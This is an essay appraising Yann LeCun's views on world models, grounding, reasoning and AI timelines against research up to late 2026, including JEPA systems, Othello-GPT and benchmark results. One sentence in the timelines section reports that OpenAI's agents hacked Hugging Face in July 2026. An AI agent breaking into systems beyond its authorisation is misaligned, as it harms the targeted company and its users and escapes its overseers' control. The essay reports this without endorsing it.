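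The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, an NVIDIA diffusion model trained on 20 million hours of video. The table gives success rates in the second laboratory, based on about ten attempts at each task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
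| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes despite considering only a tenth as many options. This supports the argument about waste. But V-JEPA 2's developers adapted Cosmos for the comparison themselves, and as far as they knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with it before. Ten attempts is also a very small sample.

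To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the system needed two extra photographs of intermediate stages, because the planner couldn't look far enough ahead to discover that it should grasp the object first. A good objective predictor might have made up for this. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

V-JEPA 2 doesn't solve the problem of uncertainty either. It is trained to make one definite prediction, a limitation that *VJEPA* (2026), a similarly named proposal for a probabilistic version, points out in the original V-JEPA. V-JEPA 2 penalises absolute differences instead of squared ones. For the turning head, every prediction between −1 and +1 then has the same average penalty, so the training doesn't favour a real position over a blur. The network can avoid the problem by leaving the head's direction out of its representation.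 That is sensible for leaves, but a car must be prepared for a pedestrian either to step into the road or to stay out of it.

Generative world models have had successes too. In September 2025 Danijar Hafner and two colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Dreamer 4, which generates video of the game Minecraft in response to a player's actions. Their agent practised inside the generated video and became the first to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Minecraft is far simpler than a kitchen, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that generating pictures is a dead end for planning.

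### JEPA after Meta

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He then started AMI Labs, which is building world models instead of chatbots and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

Some recent research aims to make JEPA simpler to train. *LeJEPA* (2025) prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. It reached 78.5% on ImageNet, well below DINOv3, but was trained on about a thousandth as many images. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), LeJEPA averaged 0.677 across nine properties of photographs, such as shape, colour and pose, against 0.656 for DINOv2 and 0.645 for DINOv3. The lead is small, and the comparison used still pictures and no actions,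 so it is only weak evidence about world models in LeCun's 2019 sense.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, published in October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun examined the hypothesis that networks trained separately on images and on text come to represent the world in the same way. They proved that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs do so exactly, up to a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene. Two captions of one photograph are such a pair, but the beginning and end of a sentence, which a language model learns from, are not.

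They then trained a text network with 109 million parameters and checked whether an image network treated the same items as similar. The overlap was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. Their method also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction on the same texts.

This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but the score measures how closely two networks agree, not what either can do. The small network can't hold a conversation, for example. Its training also relied on knowing which texts described the same image, and an image-captioning program had written many of those texts, so the pairing brought information from the pictures into the training. As Balestriero and LeCun say, their analysis doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions.

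### Robots and driverless cars in late 2026

Robots that use JEPA have improved since V-JEPA 2. In *JEPA Dots* (2026), a small system that follows instructions in everyday language succeeded in 84.9% of its tests, compared with about 69% for systems built on V-JEPA 2.1. The small system chooses its movements with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, so JEPA and diffusion may turn out to be complementary.

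*La-JEPA* (2026) reports a 95.2% success rate on 20 simulated tasks in tidy scenes, but only 56.5% when the researchers varied the scenes. Training on 50 tasks instead of 20 lowered the success rate in varied scenes to 49.9%. A child who has learned to stack plates in one kitchen keeps most of that skill in another. A competing system trained on more than 30,000 hours of human and robot recordings did far worse than La-JEPA, so a large quantity of data alone hasn't solved the problem either.

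In September 2026, LeCun complained that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does when first asked to clear the table and load the dishwasher. He also repeated his argument that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recorded driving still can't build a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere.

Self-driving cars that operate within limited areas (Level 4) are in commercial service. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. In 2019 LeCun described Waymo's method as constraining the area, mapping it in detail and adding expensive sensors (1:01:48), and he expected learning to replace much of that engineering eventually. By his account, the cars closest to full Level 4 still depend on that engineering. Driverless cars have become useful, but they haven't come close to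 learning to drive in 20 hours.

### Whether a machine needs an explicit world model

LeCun tended to treat self-supervised learning and world models as one subject. He said the main problem was learning models of the world, and that this was what self-supervised learning "is all about" (56:31). But his claims about the two are separate, and the one about self-supervised learning has much better support. LLMs and DINOv3 both rely on self-supervised learning, and neither has a separate world model of the kind he described. Researchers have found traces of world models inside text-only LLMs, but these formed without anyone having to design them.

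Atari games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers have since worked on the slow learning that LeCun complained about. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero beat the human benchmark on the median game after two hours of play. It learned a model of each game and used it to search through possible moves, much as LeCun had recommended. In 2023, BBF reached human level with the same amount of play and no planning. Prediction helped BBF learn quickly too, as part of its training was to predict its own future representations, a form of self-supervised learning.

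The case for an explicit model is strongest for robots, because practice is slow and mistakes can cause damage. V-JEPA 2 could attempt a new task from a photograph because it had a model to search, and it needed only 62 hours of robot data to learn that model. Driverless cars also give LeCun some support, since he partly credits explicit world models for the success of the best ones. But engineers built those models largely by hand, while he had wanted machines to learn them by watching.

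## How far off human-level AI was

LeCun saw learning models of the world as only the first obstacle to human-level AI. He compared the task to crossing a mountain range (1:03:24). Researchers could see the first peak, he said, but "we don't know if there are 50 mountains behind it or not". He thought earlier researchers had been too optimistic because they hadn't seen the obstacles behind the first one. His example was the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. It searched for solutions, but for most interesting problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially, so the search would take too long to finish.

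LeCun used the number 50 in an image to show that he didn't know how far off human-level AI was, so the number can't be wrong. But he did expect learning about the world by observation, as babies do, to come first. He also guessed that the first human-level machine would be "like a four year old" (1:14:45). AI hasn't since progressed in the order a child does, as AI systems were proving new theorems before any robot could reliably clear a table.

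In 2019, it was fair for LeCun to say it was too early to ask about an autonomous machine's objectives, because AI systems didn't really pursue any. But the question had become practical by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's defence that such agents do "exactly what they've been asked to do". This closely matches his 2019 account of what went wrong with HAL (1:50).

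### The tests he named

LeCun explained grounding with a pair of sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge (1:11:34). In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. He said people can tell because they know that one object goes inside the other and that big things don't fit in small ones.

Machines came close to the human score of over 92% within months. By November 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had scored 90.1% with RoBERTa, compared with GPT-2's 70.7%. RoBERTa was a version of BERT that LeCun's company had trained for longer on more text, and the researchers trained it further on about 40,000 practice problems of the same kind. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in May 2020 without any practice problems, though OpenAI found that some of the test sentences had been in the model's training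 data.

None of these networks had been trained on images of suitcases, so their success counts against LeCun's choice of example. It counts less clearly against his claim, since a network can often pick the right noun from word associations. The Allen Institute team had removed many such clues from WinoGrande, a larger set of problems on which RoBERTa scored only 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in March 2023. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and four colleagues, including Gary Marcus, accepted that machines had beaten the original test but denied that this meant they had common sense.

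The question about wind was even easier to pass. In November 2022, ChatGPT could give the textbook answer that the sun heats the Earth unevenly and air flows from high pressure to low. But LeCun was looking for the answer four- and five-year-olds often give (23:24), that moving leaves make the wind. He said a machine that gave this answer would be "onto something" (1:15:01). The answer is wrong, but a child who gives it has noticed that leaves and wind go together and has invented a cause. A system trained on thousands of examples of the right answer can't show this ability by repeating it, so the test only works on a machine that hasn't been trained on much text.

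In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that talks. LeCun said such a machine would need to know how the world works "to not be frustrating to talk to" (1:13:11). In May 2024, less than five years later, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, which answered speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the single word "her". In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which people chatted by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character.

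Samantha also learns from her life with her user, and AI has made much less progress on that. GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. But "way out of reach" was a poor description of her ability to converse, which machines gained without first learning about the world the way a baby does.

### What text leaves out

LeCun argued for grounding by saying that many things "just will never appear in text" and that "you can't really infer" them (1:12:32). The second claim matters more, because a reader can infer some facts that nobody has written down.

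In January 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave a testable example (58:26). If he puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explained this, and said that a machine trained on text would never learn it, even if it was "GPT 5000". Before the end of that year, GPT-3.5, the text-only model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could correctly answer what would happen to the object.

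LeCun may have been right that nobody had explained that objects on a table move when the table does. But many writers have described a waiter wheeling a trolley across a restaurant and then serving the food from it. A network that has to predict the second event from the first benefits from having something like the rule about tables.

One correct answer doesn't show what is going on inside a network, so researchers have examined networks directly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", without the rules or any mention of a board. The model predicted an illegal move only about once in 10,000 tries.

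Li and colleagues then trained small "probe" networks to work out, from Othello-GPT's internal activity, whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network. Most convincingly, the researchers showed that the model used its internal representation of the board to choose moves. When they altered its internal activity as if one disc had changed colour, its suggestions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

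Critics have shown that such pictures can be fragile. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed a legal turn, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A year later Vafa's group trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well but hadn't learned Newton's law of gravity and failed when asked about forces.

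Video tests are also hard for machines. In June 2025 researchers at Meta published a set of paired clips that look almost the same but have opposite answers to the same question about what happens. A system gets a point only if it is right about both clips. People scored 92.9%, the best open model 40.2%, and guessing gives 25%. V-JEPA 2, LeCun's own approach, scored 44.5% when connected to a language model. These results are too old to show much about the leading models of late 2026, but they suggest that adding video isn't enough by itself, since all these systems could process video.

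The strong version of LeCun's claim, that a network can't infer unwritten physical facts from text, is false. There is good evidence for a weaker version, that these inferences are patchy and fail in unfamiliar conditions. This weaker version has also become harder to test, because most leading models now learn from images as well as text. LeCun dismissed such additions in 2024 as "basically hacks".

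His view on language has also shifted. In 2019 he doubted that machines could really understand it without grounding. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that understanding language had turned out to be easy for machines, while understanding the real world had turned out to be hard, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korea Herald.

### Counting bytes

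LeCun's main argument for grounding now compares the amount of data in a language model's training text with the amount a young child takes in through sight. In the November 2026 version, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds) and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. Both amounts are roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

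When he gave the Lex Fridman Podcast the same argument in March 2024 (4:08), the numbers were very different.

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 60 to 90 TB |
| Visual data per second | 20 MB | 2 MB |
| Total visual data by age four | About 1,150 TB | About 115 TB |
| Visual data divided by text | About 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

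The child's advantage has almost disappeared, mostly because LeCun cut the rate for the optic nerves by a factor of ten. A third version, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, uses one megabyte a second. The lower figures are probably more accurate. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 megabytes. LeCun has kept the same conclusion as the numbers changed, which suggests that it never depended much on them.

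The deeper problem is that bytes don't measure useful information. At two megabytes a second, a baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes but learns little except about that ceiling. The same amount of data would hold 2.4 billion words at three bytes each, which is most of what BERT learned from. Fridman raised this objection in 2024 (5:57), saying that language is already highly compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the world. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate description of what people perceive and imagine. For example, someone who pictures a water bottle turned on its side doesn't do it in words.

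Redundancy is useful because self-supervised learning depends on it. A child who watches a thousand things fall can discover what they have in common. But people who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, and they still grow up with language and common sense. Their case shows that the number of bytes from the eyes can't be what matters. It doesn't refute the need for grounding, because they have touch and hearing, and in 2019 LeCun accepted touch as a form of grounding (1:12:21).

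### Fixed layers and repeated steps

LeCun's technical point about reasoning has aged better. He said reasoning needs a working memory and a network that reads from it, processes what it retrieves, and repeats this many times (14:57). A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, had a kind of memory but no repetition, and its "fixed number of layers" limited how many steps it could take (15:42).

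A transformer with 100 layers performs 100 steps in sequence before it produces each word, however hard the question is. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps the cups 10,000 times, and asks where the ball is. A person follows the ball one swap at a time. The transformer has to reach the answer in 100 steps, so it needs a shortcut that handles many swaps at once.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are problems that very wide circuits can solve in a fixed number of layers. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, the class excludes problems like the cups with any number of swaps. No fixed network of this kind could then handle every list of swaps in a single pass, although a bigger one could handle longer lists.

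Chain of thought adds the missing repetition. When the model writes "the ball is under cup 3", that text becomes part of its input for the next step and serves as its working memory. The model runs through all its layers again for each new word, so writing 10,000 words of reasoning allows up to a million steps in sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve the cups problem for any number of swaps if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the length of the problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

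In practice, training has produced language models that can write useful intermediate steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the language model PaLM a few examples with the working written out, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. It solved 74% of the problems on a mathematics competition for strong American school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

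LeCun was right that reasoning needs repeated steps, but he didn't foresee that the network's own output could provide them, and he was slow to see how far this would go. In March 2024, two years after Wei's results, he was still saying that an LLM "doesn't think about its answer" (16:29). In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview published in early 2026 (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he conceded that some systems generate many chains and choose the best, but he called this "a very primitive form" of search. He thinks search should happen in an abstract representation instead of in words. That might well be more efficient, since a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits.

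### What AI could do by late 2026

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. LeCun had said in 2024 that an LLM mostly retrieves knowledge it has accumulated, but there was no existing proof to retrieve. In Seoul, a month before the proof, he attributed LLMs' success in mathematics and programming to the predictable sequences in those subjects. Mathematics does have the unusual advantage that a computer can check a proof, so a system can learn from its failures without a human teacher.

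METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software, and those behind the 27-hour figure have checkable answers.

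Recent models look less impressive on work without a clear answer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. An employee who was 82% as good as expected at everything might still be useful, but Epoch would have to check all of their work.

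ARC-AGI-3 is the test most directly relevant to world models. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

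This result is awkward for LeCun, who said at Brown University in April 2026 that almost none of the current agents could predict the outcomes of their actions (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). A system would probably need some of that ability to do well in these environments. But the environments are small and tidy, and success there doesn't imply that a model could predict what happens in a kitchen.

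### His later forecasts

LeCun has never said that human-level AI is impossible. In the interview with Manyika he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually match people in all domains, though only after "a few conceptual breakthroughs". His estimates of when have become more specific since 2019:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | An assistant like *Her* is "way out of reach" |
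| October 2024 | Human-level AI will take years, "if not a decade" |
| January 2025 | A new paradigm will replace current LLMs within three to five years |
| April 2026 | At best, researchers may be convinced within five years that they are on a good path |

Reports have often made LeCun's October 2024 forecast sound firmer than it was by presenting it as a prediction of ten years, as in dig.watch's headline *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*. That month he told students at Columbia University that existing systems understood the world less well than a house cat (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

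LeCun hasn't moved his forecasts closer as AI systems have improved. His April 2026 forecast is, if anything, more cautious than the one from 2024, since it allows until 2031 just to find a promising path. His reason was that AI had always turned out to be harder than people thought over the previous 70 years. That is a sensible warning about AI in general, but it doesn't fit mathematics and programming, where AI has progressed faster since 2024 than he expected.

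The forecast from January 2025 can be checked between 2028 and 2030. So far, developers have added reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools to LLMs without replacing them. Whether this is already a new paradigm depends on what counts as an LLM, and so does the truth of LeCun's blunter statements. At Brown he called the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". But he told Manyika that systems which search through many chains of thought are "no longer pure LLMs", and if each successful addition turns an LLM into something else, his prediction can't be proved wrong.

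LeCun's claim would be testable if he applied it to any system that starts from a language model and has no separately trained world model. He would be wrong if such a system matched people across the range of what they can do, including physical work. By December 2026 none had, though several had come much closer in office work than his 2019 remarks suggested.
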